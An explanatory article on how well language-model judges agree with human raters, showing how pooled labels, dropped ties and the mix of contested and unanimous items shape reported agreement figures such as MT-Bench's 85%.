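# How well language-model judges agree with human raters on contested and uncontested items

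## How a model judge is compared with human raters, and why raters split

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) prompted to grade text. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to check summaries, translations and code, mainly because human graders are slower and cost more. People trust the verdicts because they often match human ones. When all the human raters give an item the same answer, the judge has one answer to match, but when they split, a judge that sides with the larger group still disagrees with the rest.

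### Scores, choices and the pooled label

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the two main judging formats as direct assessment, in which the judge scores a single response, and pairwise comparison, in which it picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a very short judging prompt for each format. For direct assessment, the judge must give a whole number from 0 to 100, considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. For pairwise comparison, it must pick the better response and may declare a tie only if the two are "truly indistinguishable", which leaves it little room to report that two very different responses would divide readers evenly.

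To evaluate a model judge, researchers have several people score each item, combine their scores into one value, and measure how closely the judge matches it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) call this value the pooled label in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*. It is usually the median or mean for scores and the majority vote for choices. Suppose three people give a summary 2, 4 and 5. The median is 4, so a judge that answers 4 counts as exactly right, even though only one of the three people gave that score.

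Pooling human labels also changes the measured agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with three human coders, first one coder at a time and then against the label that at least two of the three had chosen. The texts, instructions and model outputs stayed the same, but the models generally agreed more closely with the majority label. This makes sense, since a majority vote removes one person's slips and odd opinions. A judge's agreement with a pooled label is therefore not comparable with the agreement between two people.

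### Percentage agreement and Krippendorff's alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is a percentage. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, calculate it for each item, so if three of five raters give the same label, agreement on that item is 60%. Across a dataset, it is the share of items on which the judge matches the pooled label. This percentage can be high even if the raters haven't read the items, because two raters who say "fine" to nearly everything will match nearly all the time.

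Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For unordered labels, the expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from both raters' pooled labels differ. Alpha is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they disagree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative when they disagree more often than that.

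For example, a person and a judge each label ten chatbot replies "safe" or "unsafe". Both label nine of them "safe", but the judge labels the tenth "unsafe" and the person labels it "safe". They agree on 90% of the items, so the observed disagreement is 0.1. Together, they have given nineteen "safe" labels and one "unsafe" label. The chance that two labels drawn at random from these twenty, without replacement, differ is 2 × 19 × 1 ÷ (20 × 19), which is also 0.1. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 0.

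That looks harsh for 90% agreement, but it is fair. What anyone wants to know about these replies is whether the two raters can pick out the unsafe ones, and the data hold no evidence that they can. With a different mix of labels, the same 90% gives a very different alpha:

| Ten items, one of them a mismatch | Percentage agreement | Expected disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 both "safe" | 90% | 0.10 | 0 |
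| 8 both "safe", 1 both "unsafe" | 90% | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 5 both "safe", 4 both "unsafe" | 90% | 0.52 | 0.81 |

A single shared "unsafe" lifts alpha from 0 to 0.63, so the coefficient is also very jumpy when one label is rare.

This happened with *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should use a user's remembered preferences. Two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their Cohen's kappa was 0. Kappa is an older chance-corrected coefficient than alpha. It estimates chance agreement from each rater's separate label frequencies, while alpha pools them. The two coefficients are usually close for two raters and unordered labels. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two raters match on six of ten items, which gives an alpha of 0.095 and a kappa of 0.091.

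*Reliability without Validity* (2026) calls the gap between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation". Skewed labels are common in safety work, where nearly every answer to a question such as "did the model refuse?" may be "no". Neither raw agreement nor alpha is much use alone on such data, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports both because of the skew.

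For ratings on a scale, alpha can also weight each disagreement by its size, so that 1 against 5 counts for more than 1 against 2. For one small dataset, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when treating the values as unordered labels, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as evenly spaced numbers.

A deeper objection to using alpha on a judge is that the coefficient assumes interchangeable raters who follow the same instructions. Elangovan and colleagues argue that a model is not interchangeable with a human rater. Human mistakes are largely random, so a second round of labelling tends to expose them, while a model can make the same mistake every time, which agreement coefficients cannot detect.

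Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, ran this kind of validation on 11 models and 20 datasets. Where they had individual ratings, they used a single rater's estimated agreement with the pooled human label as a ceiling. Agreement between models and humans varied across datasets. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.72 on QAGS, which tests whether summaries are factually consistent with their sources, against a human ceiling of 0.74. On the safety dataset DICES-990, its kappa was −0.24 and the human ceiling was only 0.27. The researchers advise validating a judge separately on each task. The low human ceiling on DICES-990 also makes it unclear what a judge should be expected to match there.

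### Where studies draw the line between consensus and contested

An item is a consensus item if all or nearly all raters gave it the same rating, and contested if they split. There is no standard cut-off between the two. He and colleagues re-analysed three sets of software engineering ratings and needed a different rule for each. The data that Elangovan and colleagues sorted included sentence pairs that five people had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of chatbot responses where raters preferred opposite responses.

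| Items | Raters per item | Consensus | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, scored 1–5 | 3 | all three scores match | all three scores differ |
| Commit messages, scored 0–4 | 6 | all six scores match | highest and lowest differ by 2 or more |
| Code readability, scored 1–5 | 9 | at least 5 match the median | fewer than 3 match the median |
| Sentence pairs, three labels | 5 | all five labels match | fewer than 4 match the majority |
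| Response pairs | 3 to 5 | nobody rejects the majority's choice | raters prefer opposite responses, and not all of them only slightly |

The first three rows and the fourth also have a middle group. Researchers call each such group of items a stratum.

These rules measure different things. Counting how many raters match ignores how far apart their scores are, so three people who score a summary 3, 4 and 5 land in the same group as three who score it 1, 3 and 5. The range does reflect distance, but one stray rating among six is enough to make an item contested. Panel size also affects the grouping. Two matching raters out of three (67%) put a code summary in the middle group, while five out of nine (56%) put a readability item in the top group.

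The share of contested items is therefore hard to compare across studies. In the code summaries, all three raters differed on between 3% and 12% of items, depending on the criterion and the programming language. For commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes, the contested share was 45% to 50%. Some of that difference may come from the task, but the commit messages also had six raters instead of three, which allowed more chances for disagreement.

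### Close pairs and polarised pairs

Raters can split in two quite different situations. Suppose four raters compare two replies on a scale from −2 (the second is much better) to +2 (the first is much better).

In the first case, a user asks for the capital of Australia. Both replies say Canberra, and one adds a sentence about where the city is. The four ratings are +1, 0, 0 and −1. This is a close pair because no rater strongly prefers either reply.

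The second case uses one of Zhang and colleagues' example prompts, in which a user asks what concepts to put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One reply refuses, and the other calls the question fascinating and engages with it. Suppose two raters think the refusal absurd and two think it the only responsible answer. The ratings would then be +2, +2, −2 and −2, making this a polarised pair.

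Both cases have a mean of 0 and no majority, and a judge that answers "tie" gets the same credit for both. A tie is a fair summary of the Canberra ratings, but no rater judged the video game a tie.

The rule in *Diverging Preferences* is meant to separate real disagreements from close calls. It starts with pairs on which raters preferred opposite responses, then drops those on which every rater had only a slight preference or chose a tie. This should remove most close pairs. It still includes mixed cases, such as one strong preference against one slight one, so Zhang and colleagues also report a stricter subset with strong preferences on both sides.

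### How often raters split

Most of the numbers come from two datasets. MultiPref holds 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses, each rated by two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. Each rater picks the better response or declares a tie, and says whether the preference is clear or slight. In HelpSteer2, from the chipmaker Nvidia, three to five raters per item score each response separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, rather than comparing responses directly. Zhang and colleagues took the difference between two responses' scores and treated one point as a slight preference and two or more as a strong one.

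By their definition, preferences diverge on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Raters have strong preferences in opposite directions on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has fewer splits overall but more strong ones, which may be partly because preferences there are calculated from scores. A rater who gave one response a 2 and the other a 4 counts as having a strong preference without ever having called the difference large. Agreement between raters was low in both sets, with a kappa (weighted by the size of the disagreement) of 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2.

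Using a looser count, Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that the two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. That is higher than 39% even though it involves only two of the four raters, so it must include milder disagreements that the stricter rule leaves out. When two experts disagree, there is no majority, and whoever builds the dataset has to invent a tie-breaking rule. The "expert majority" label for about half of MultiPref therefore comes from such a rule.

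Raters agree far more in the version of HelpSteer2 that most people download than in the raw ratings. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) explain in *HelpSteer2* that they added two raters whenever the first three ratings were more than two points apart, then kept only the three ratings that agreed best. Their vendor removed raters who often disagreed with others, and the team dropped the samples that still had a wide spread, about 10% of the total. These steps removed roughly half of all annotations and raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 and then to 0.791. This was a sensible way to get clean training data, but a judge validated on the published set is tested mostly on items that were filtered for agreement. Zhang and colleagues worked from the unfiltered ratings.

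### What the raters were disagreeing about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Verbosity was the most common in both datasets.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
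| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: one reply complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

A pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. In one verbosity example, two answers to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift were 356 and 53 words long. The big difference between the columns is in refusals, probably because of the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a collection built to test harmlessness, whereas over 95% of HelpSteer2's come from conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share.

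It seems safe to conclude from these percentages that verbosity and format matter a lot, but not to rank the smaller categories exactly. Three members of the team labelled the same 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only an identical set of causes counted as a match, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8 and treat values between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions, so MultiPref just meets the lower threshold and HelpSteer2 falls short. The samples are also small. Even with 100 pairs, a share of 38% has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way.

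### Rater error or real difference

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most splits come from individual preferences rather than mistakes, and that over 75% are influenced by factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. Their categories mostly fit this conclusion. Someone who prefers a 53-word answer about necklaces to a 356-word one has not misread the longer answer, and the same is true of splits over format, complexity and taste. Splits over refusals have more to do with values than taste, since raters disagree about how an assistant ought to behave, but they aren't lapses of attention either.

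Raters can also split because a prompt is underspecified. When two models were told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a kind of database), one described itself as robust and scalable, while the other printed a command prompt and waited for input. Raters who disagreed about these responses may want the same thing from a given request but have read this one differently, in which case one more sentence from the user could have resolved the disagreement.

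Only the errors category looks even partly like rater error. One rater may miss a false statement that another catches, which is a mistake. But both may also notice it and disagree about how much it spoils an otherwise useful answer.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the 75% figure makes it look. The coders were not the raters, so they had to infer the raters' reasons. They also coded only the pairs on which raters disagreed. Many response pairs differ in length, and without the same coding of pairs on which all raters agreed, we can't tell how much more often length differs when raters disagree.

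Other work suggests that noise plays a larger part. As the HelpSteer2 team raised its agreement figures, it also clarified its guidelines on edge cases, such as how to score helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. Some of the early disagreement was probably confusion about the task, but the team also discarded ratings, so it is impossible to say how much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two other datasets of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms, and found that typical annotators, not just careless ones, treat similar prompts inconsistently. A disagreement between two people on one prompt therefore need not reflect a lasting difference between them.

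*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the responses. Re-reading was associated with agreement, and long, looping paths through the text were associated with disagreement. The looping might be a sign of hesitation. If so, some contested items are ones that people found hard, rather than ones on which they held firm and opposite views. Having the same raters judge the same pairs twice would help to distinguish these cases, because a rater who prefers short answers should choose the same way again, while a slip mostly should not recur.

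## How leaving out ties raises the headline agreement figure

The best-known figure in support of LLM judges is 85%, the rate at which GPT-4 agreed with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reported it in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, along with an 81% agreement rate among the experts themselves. Both figures exclude every comparison that either rater called a tie. When ties are included, agreement falls to 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts.

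MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, such as writing, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. Six models answered them: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Six models give fifteen pairings, or 1,200 pairs of answers per turn. The 58 human raters, whom the study counts as experts, were mostly graduate students. They compared two anonymous answers at a time, voting once on the first turn and again on the follow-up. They cast about 3,000 votes on a possible 2,400 pairs, which means many pairs had one vote or none.

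GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in both orders. The researchers recorded a winner only if it chose the same answer both times. If its choice changed with the order, they recorded a tie. A GPT-4 "tie" can therefore mean either that the model rated the answers equal or that its choice changed with their order. The researchers told human raters to "use the tie button sparsely", so some pairs that people found equally good probably ended up with a winner anyway. Raters could also skip up to five questions if they weren't confident.

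### Counting the same votes in two ways

Zheng and colleagues published agreement figures both with and without ties. The figure with ties allows three verdicts and includes every comparison, while the figure without ties includes only comparisons where both sides picked a winner. They did not publish the agreement on the excluded comparisons, so the last two columns here are calculated from their figures.

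| Comparison | With ties | Without ties | Dropped | Agreement on the dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human, first turn | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 | 484 | about 32% |
| Two humans, first turn | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 | 242 | about 27% |
| GPT-4 and a human, second turn | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 | 461 | about 30% |
| Two humans, second turn | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 | 233 | about 36% |

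In the first row, 66% of all 1,343 comparisons is about 886 matches, and 85% of the 859 kept comparisons is about 730. The other 156 matches must be among the 484 dropped comparisons, which gives an agreement rate of 32% for those. This assumes that every comparison has equal weight, and the results could be off by two or three points because the published percentages are rounded. GPT-4 does slightly better than the humans on the dropped comparisons in the first turn and slightly worse in the second, so neither looks reliably better at recognising a tie.

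The 32% agreement on the dropped comparisons is above the 20% expected by chance. If two voters choose at random among three verdicts, one of which is a tie, there are nine equally likely combinations. Three of the nine are matches, so chance agreement across all comparisons is one third. Four combinations contain no tie, and two of those are matches, so chance agreement without ties is 50%. The dropped comparisons correspond to the other five combinations, which contain at least one tie. The only match among these is when both voters choose a tie, so chance agreement is one in five, or 20%.

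A 20% baseline is too high for these raters, because they didn't choose at random and called ties fairly rarely. The first-turn figures imply that about 21% of the votes in the human pairs were ties. If two people each called ties at that rate without regard to the answers, both would call a tie in only about 12% of the comparisons where at least one did. The actual figure is 27%, more than double that, so people do share some weak sense of which pairs are close.

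By the same arithmetic, most of GPT-4's first-turn disagreements with people involved a tie. GPT-4 and a human gave different verdicts in about 457 comparisons, and in about 328 of these (72%) one called a tie and the other picked a winner. They picked opposite winners in only about 129 comparisons, or one in ten of the total. When two humans disagreed, 66% of their disagreements involved a tie.

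A newer experiment, reported in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), found nearly the same proportion. Six people compared 120 pairs of answers, and the researchers excluded one person who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the cases where two of the remaining five differed, one called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, their average kappa was 0.68. Much of the recorded disagreement is about how large a difference must be before one answer counts as slightly better.

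### Why 85% can exceed the human rate

GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Zheng and colleagues point out that the human figure can be lower for a purely arithmetical reason, so the gap need not mean that GPT-4 understood the experts better than they understood each other. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds. Any judge that usually sides with the majority will have a higher agreement rate than the people have with each other.

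They therefore also compared individual raters with the majority vote, which sets an upper limit on how well any judge can match individual raters. In the first turn, that limit was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4 fell 5 points short of the limit without ties and 15 points short with them, so leaving out ties raises its score and hides most of its room for improvement.

### Weaker judges gain the most

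The study also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. The researchers tested three judges on a sample of about 3,000 votes. The share of votes left out can again be calculated from the published counts.

| Judge | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 37% |
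| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 49% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% | 52% |

Claude's agreement with human raters is three points below GPT-4's when ties are left out and eleven points below when they are included. Zheng and colleagues noticed this too, and added that GPT-4 gave a definite verdict far more often and had less position bias.

The biggest flaw in the count without ties seems to me to be that the judge's own verdicts affect which comparisons are included. When its verdict changes with the order of the answers, the comparison becomes a tie and is left out, so position bias doesn't lower the agreement figure. A judge that picked a winner only in the easiest tenth of cases could score close to 100%, and a reader who saw only the percentage couldn't tell. Anyone quoting agreement without ties should at least give the number of comparisons behind it.

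### Close pairs drop out, polarised pairs stay

Leaving out ties only partly separates consensus items from contested ones, so the 85% does not describe consensus items alone. The two earlier examples show this. For the question about the capital of Australia, the four ratings were +1, 0, 0 and −1. Five of the six possible pairs of raters contain at least one tie, so only the pair with +1 and −1 remains when ties are left out. For the video game prompt, rated +2, +2, −2 and −2, all six pairs remain, and in four of them the raters flatly disagree.

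Leaving out ties thus removes most of the votes on a close pair and none of the votes on a polarised one. Much disagreement remains in MT-Bench even without ties. Experts who both picked a winner agreed 81% of the time and picked opposite winners 19% of the time. The votes don't record how strongly a rater felt. Some of that 19% may come from raters who saw little difference but followed the instruction to avoid ties, and some from raters who firmly disagreed.

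Some evidence suggests that raters did not feel strongly about many of their votes. When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This does not show that GPT-4 judged those cases better, because people may accept a fluent explanation whether or not it is right.

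The agreement figure also depends on which models are compared. Even without ties, agreement between GPT-4 and humans rose from 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for those furthest apart. MT-Bench included LLaMA-13B, a base model with no training as an assistant, and comparisons between it and GPT-4 are among the easiest to judge. Six evenly matched models would have given a lower figure with the same judge and raters.

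The 85% figure measures how often GPT-4 and a person pick the same winner when both pick one. That is a reasonable measure for ranking chatbots by how often they win, since a tie favours neither model. But for someone who wants to know how often GPT-4's verdict would match a person's on the next pair of answers, the study's figure is 66%.

### Accuracy and alpha on the same benchmark

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tested three newer judges on MT-Bench. They used the 761 comparisons that had at least two human votes, and kept the ties. They report accuracy against the majority human vote and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Their version of alpha weights each disagreement by its size, placing a tie between the two possible winners.

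| Compared with humans | Accuracy | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Other humans | 0.827 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4 | 0.671 | 0.396 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.719 | 0.426 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.668 | 0.385 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.556 | 0.239 |

GPT-4's 0.671 is close to the 67% and 68% that Zheng and colleagues found against the majority vote with ties included. No alpha in the table, including the one for humans, comes near 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

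Haldar and Hockenmaier rightly argue that accuracy is inflated because it makes no allowance for chance, but that probably isn't the only reason human accuracy is so high. Of the 761 comparisons, 599 had exactly two votes. If the two people agree, both match the majority. If they differ, there is no majority, and one of them matches the label whichever vote is chosen. If two people agree 65% of the time, roughly what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included, their accuracy would be 65% plus half of the remaining 35%, or 82.5%, which is almost exactly the reported 0.827.

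The 16-point accuracy gap between humans and GPT-4 makes the model look worse than it should, because the majority includes the human rater's own vote but not GPT-4's. The gap in alpha is only 0.08, and I would trust it more. Some of the newer judges' disagreement with people comes from inconsistency between their own runs. Qwen 3, the best judge in the table, gave the same verdict in all three of its runs on only 61.3% of comparisons.

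### The same practice in 2025 and 2026

The judges in use have changed completely since 2023, but many studies still remove ties before validating them. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) checked a judge that scores answers for correctness. People compared 96 pairs of conversations and marked 39 (41%) as equally good. On the other 57, the judge's ranking matched the human preference 41 times (71.9%, 95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). The study reports all these counts and limits its conclusion to cases in which a person sees a difference.

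The losses are larger in *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), which tests whether text-only models can draw small pictures by writing code. Two people compared 350 pairs of pictures and agreed on 70.6%, or about 247 pairs. Two judge models that can read images matched the human verdict 82.4% and 76.7% of the time. But those percentages come from only 74 and 60 pairs, because the researchers left out pairs on which the two people disagreed, pairs that both people called a tie, and pairs for which the judge picked no winner. The first figure therefore omits about 79% of the pairs and the second about 83%. The paper's conclusion describes the two rates as covering the pairs on which the annotators agreed, but that would be more than three times as many pairs as either rate includes.

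Dropping ties can also inflate the human standard that a judge has to meet. In *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) had people compare two explanations of why an image was or wasn't made by AI, and choose either explanation, a tie or "both bad". Two people labelled the same 100 items and agreed on 68% of them. On the items where both chose a winner, they agreed 98.3% of the time. The abstract gives only this higher figure, next to 88.76% for the best judge. A rate of 98.3% is possible only if 58 to 60 items were left, so about 40% were dropped. The two people gave the same label to only about a quarter of the dropped items. Yang and colleagues suggest that the raters had different thresholds for poor quality, so that one rater would call both explanations bad when the other thought one was slightly better.

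The original MT-Bench figures are still used for comparison. *MindTailor* (2026), a system that writes emotional support for people posting on Reddit, reports judge-human agreement of 49% to 69% with ties and 58% to 77% without. Reporting both is good practice, but the paper compares them with the 63% and 81% from MT-Bench, which come from graduate students comparing answers to general questions. MindTailor's human raters were five people with graduate training in psychology, and there is no reason to expect them to agree at the same rate on replies to someone in distress.

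Some benchmarks leave out more than ties. *RubricRM* (2026), which trains judges for generated images, includes a "verified" test set that keeps a pair only if three experts all agree with the original label. This removes pairs that split the experts as well as close ones, so a score on this set covers only consensus items.

Other researchers keep the ties. *Omni-Reward* (2025) scores judges both with and without ties and calls the version with ties more challenging. *LLMAdBench* (2026), on advertising in chatbot answers, treats a tie as a third label and checks how often each judge uses it. The majority vote of eight judges scored only about 48% to 50% on that benchmark.

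*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work tasks, gives half credit when one side calls a tie and the other picks a winner. On this measure, its automated grader agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Half credit would put GPT-4 at about 78% on the first turn of MT-Bench, so the same votes can produce 66%, 78% or 85% depending on how ties are counted. Half credit keeps every comparison, but it also raises the score from guessing, since two voters choosing at random among three verdicts would get 56%. It still treats a tie as the midpoint between the two possible winners. On the video game prompt, where the four raters split evenly between the replies, a judge would average half credit whether it called a tie or picked either reply.

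## Agreement when items are sorted by how far humans agree

Leaving out ties only roughly separates consensus items from contested ones. To separate them directly, Elangovan and colleagues grouped items by the share of people who chose the majority label and measured a judge's agreement with people in each group.

### A judge's score on unanimous and split items

Their largest datasets, MNLI and SNLI, hold about 10,000 sentence pairs each. Five people labelled each pair according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A judge does much the same thing when it checks whether a source supports a summary.

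In one pair, the first sentence describes two women embracing while holding takeaway packages, and the second describes men fighting outside a deli. All five people called this a contradiction, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, answered "neither". In another pair, the first sentence describes families queuing for an amusement park ride, and the second describes people queuing at a restaurant. Three people called this a contradiction. The other two thought the second sentence followed from the first, which looks more like a slip than a difference of opinion.

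The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They ran each model 20 times per item and took its most common answer. They mostly reused prompts written for GPT-4 and didn't tune them for each model, so the scores are probably lower than these models could reach. The most detailed results are for Sonnet. On the main part of MNLI, it matched the human majority on 82% of items overall, but the rate varied a lot between strata. The last two columns here are calculated from the first two.

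| How the five people voted | Share of items | Sonnet matches the majority | Share of all matches | Share of all mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 58% | 89% | 64% | 35% |
| Four agree | 25% | 78% | 24% | 30% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 61% | 12% | 34% |

Sonnet's high score comes only partly from easy items. Unanimous items supply 64% of the matches, slightly more than their 58% share of the data. Without them, Sonnet's score would fall from 82% to about 71%, still well above the 33% that a judge would get by guessing among three labels.

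More surprisingly, over a third of the mismatches are on items where all five people gave the same answer. Sonnet has probably made a mistake when it disagrees with all five, whereas when it disagrees with a three-to-two majority, it may be agreeing with the other two people, and nobody can be certain it is wrong. The mismatches on unanimous items are therefore a good place to start when improving a judge, but a single agreement figure doesn't show how many there are.

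The other datasets give similar results. On a second part of MNLI, drawn from different kinds of text, Sonnet matched the human majority on 90% of the unanimous items, 77% of the middle group and 62% of the most split items. On SNLI the figures were 80%, 76% and 61%. Sonnet's scores on the most split items are almost the same in all three sets, which differ mainly on the unanimous items.

### How the mix of items moves the headline

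The overall figure is a weighted average, so it changes with the mix of items even if the judge's score on each group stays the same. The next table keeps Sonnet's three MNLI scores fixed at 89%, 78% and 61% and changes only the proportions. Two of the mixes come from the software engineering data that He and colleagues sorted. They used different sorting rules, so these rows use only their proportions.

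| Mix of items | Unanimous | Middle | Contested | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous items only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| As in Java code summaries, rated for conciseness | 64% | 33% | 3% | 85% |
| MNLI as it is | 58% | 25% | 16% | 82% |
| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | 76% |
| As in commit messages, rated for describing the change | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% | 71% |
| Contested items only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 61% |

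The same judge's agreement with human raters could therefore be 85% or 71%, depending on which of the two real mixes of contested and uncontested items its test set resembled. Discarding items with a wide spread of ratings, as HelpSteer2 did, will usually raise every judge's score on that dataset, even though the judges are no better.

Elangovan and colleagues found a real case of this when they examined Llama-3-70B on two of the datasets from Bavaresco and colleagues' comparison. The model matched the human majority on 97% of 60 chatbot replies rated for whether they were understandable, but on only 87% of 953 summaries rated for factual consistency. It looks ten points worse at checking facts. However, people were unanimous on 97% of the chatbot replies and only 66% of the summaries. On unanimous items alone, the scores were 97% and 94%, so most of the gap came from the mix. (The 97% is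 itself a weak result. Nearly every reply was understandable, and the model's alpha against the human majority was −0.01.)

A judge's agreement with human raters doesn't always rise with consensus among them, though. In DICES-350, between 100 and 150 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations for safety, so no item was unanimous. Llama-3-70B matched the majority on 43% of the items where people were most divided, 39% of those in the middle and 34% of those where at least 80% of people agreed, so adding consensus items to this dataset would lower its score. The researchers say the result needs much deeper investigation. One possible explanation is that the model applies a different standard for what counts as unsafe, in which case it would disagree with the raters most reliably on the items they find clear.

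### Behind people where they agree, ahead where they split

The figures so far describe the judge alone. Comparing the judge with people appears to give the opposite result. In the alphas for Sonnet on MNLI, the human column shows agreement among the five raters, and the judge column shows agreement between Sonnet and the raters' majority label.

| How the five people voted | Human alpha | Sonnet's alpha | Sonnet's lead |
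|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| All five agree | 1.00 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Four agree | 0.39 | 0.66 | +0.27 |
| Three or fewer agree | 0.04 | 0.37 | +0.33 |

Sonnet nearly ties with people in the top row because that row combines a clear deficit on the unanimous items with large leads on the rest. Elangovan and colleagues argue that judges seem good at approximating the human majority largely because the labels are noisy. They reason that if a judge really tracked the majority, its gap with people should vanish when people are unanimous, but those are the items on which it trails them.

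I find their argument about the unanimous items convincing. The leads on the other items should be interpreted more cautiously, because the sorting rule largely determines the human alphas. Five raters form ten pairs. If four of them agree, six pairs match, and if they split three to two, four pairs match. With three labels in roughly equal use, those rates give alphas of about 0.40 and 0.10, whoever the raters are. The actual human alphas were 0.39 and 0.04, and the second is a little lower because some votes split three ways.

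The two columns also use different standards, because only the judge is compared with a majority. The study's percentages allow a closer comparison, since they measure people against the majority too. People match it 100%, 80% and 60% of the time in the three strata, and Sonnet matches it 89%, 78% and 61% of the time. Sonnet's large lead on contested items disappears, because it matches the majority there about as often as a rater picked at random from the five. On unanimous items it does clearly worse. This comparison slightly favours people, because their own votes help to make the majority. He and colleagues scored held-out raters in the same way as the judge and also found reasons to doubt the lead.

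Models released since 2024 show the same pattern. He and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 rate how adequately summaries described Python code. On unanimous items, the models had alphas of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.52, compared with a human alpha of 1.00. On contested items, their alphas fell to 0.40, 0.36 and 0.27, but human alpha fell further, to −0.02.

Sonnet's verdicts were almost as consistent on contested items as on uncontested ones. Across 20 runs, its alpha with itself was 0.97 on unanimous MNLI items and 0.93 on those that most split human raters, even though the researchers had set the sampling to encourage variation. A developer who ran this judge repeatedly and got the same verdict each time would learn very little about whether people agreed on the item.

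### Summaries and chatbot answers

MNLI has three unordered labels, but many judges score on a scale. To study scaled ratings, Elangovan and colleagues used SummEval, in which three experts rated each of 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5. They compared Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet with published scores from G-Eval, an earlier judging method that uses GPT-4.

| Criterion and stratum | Share of items | Human alpha | G-Eval | Mistral | Sonnet |
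|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, all items | 100% | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Coherence, all three ratings match | 12% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Coherence, all three ratings differ | 21% | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Relevance, all items | 100% | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Relevance, all three ratings match | 14% | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Relevance, all three ratings differ | 19% | −0.09 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

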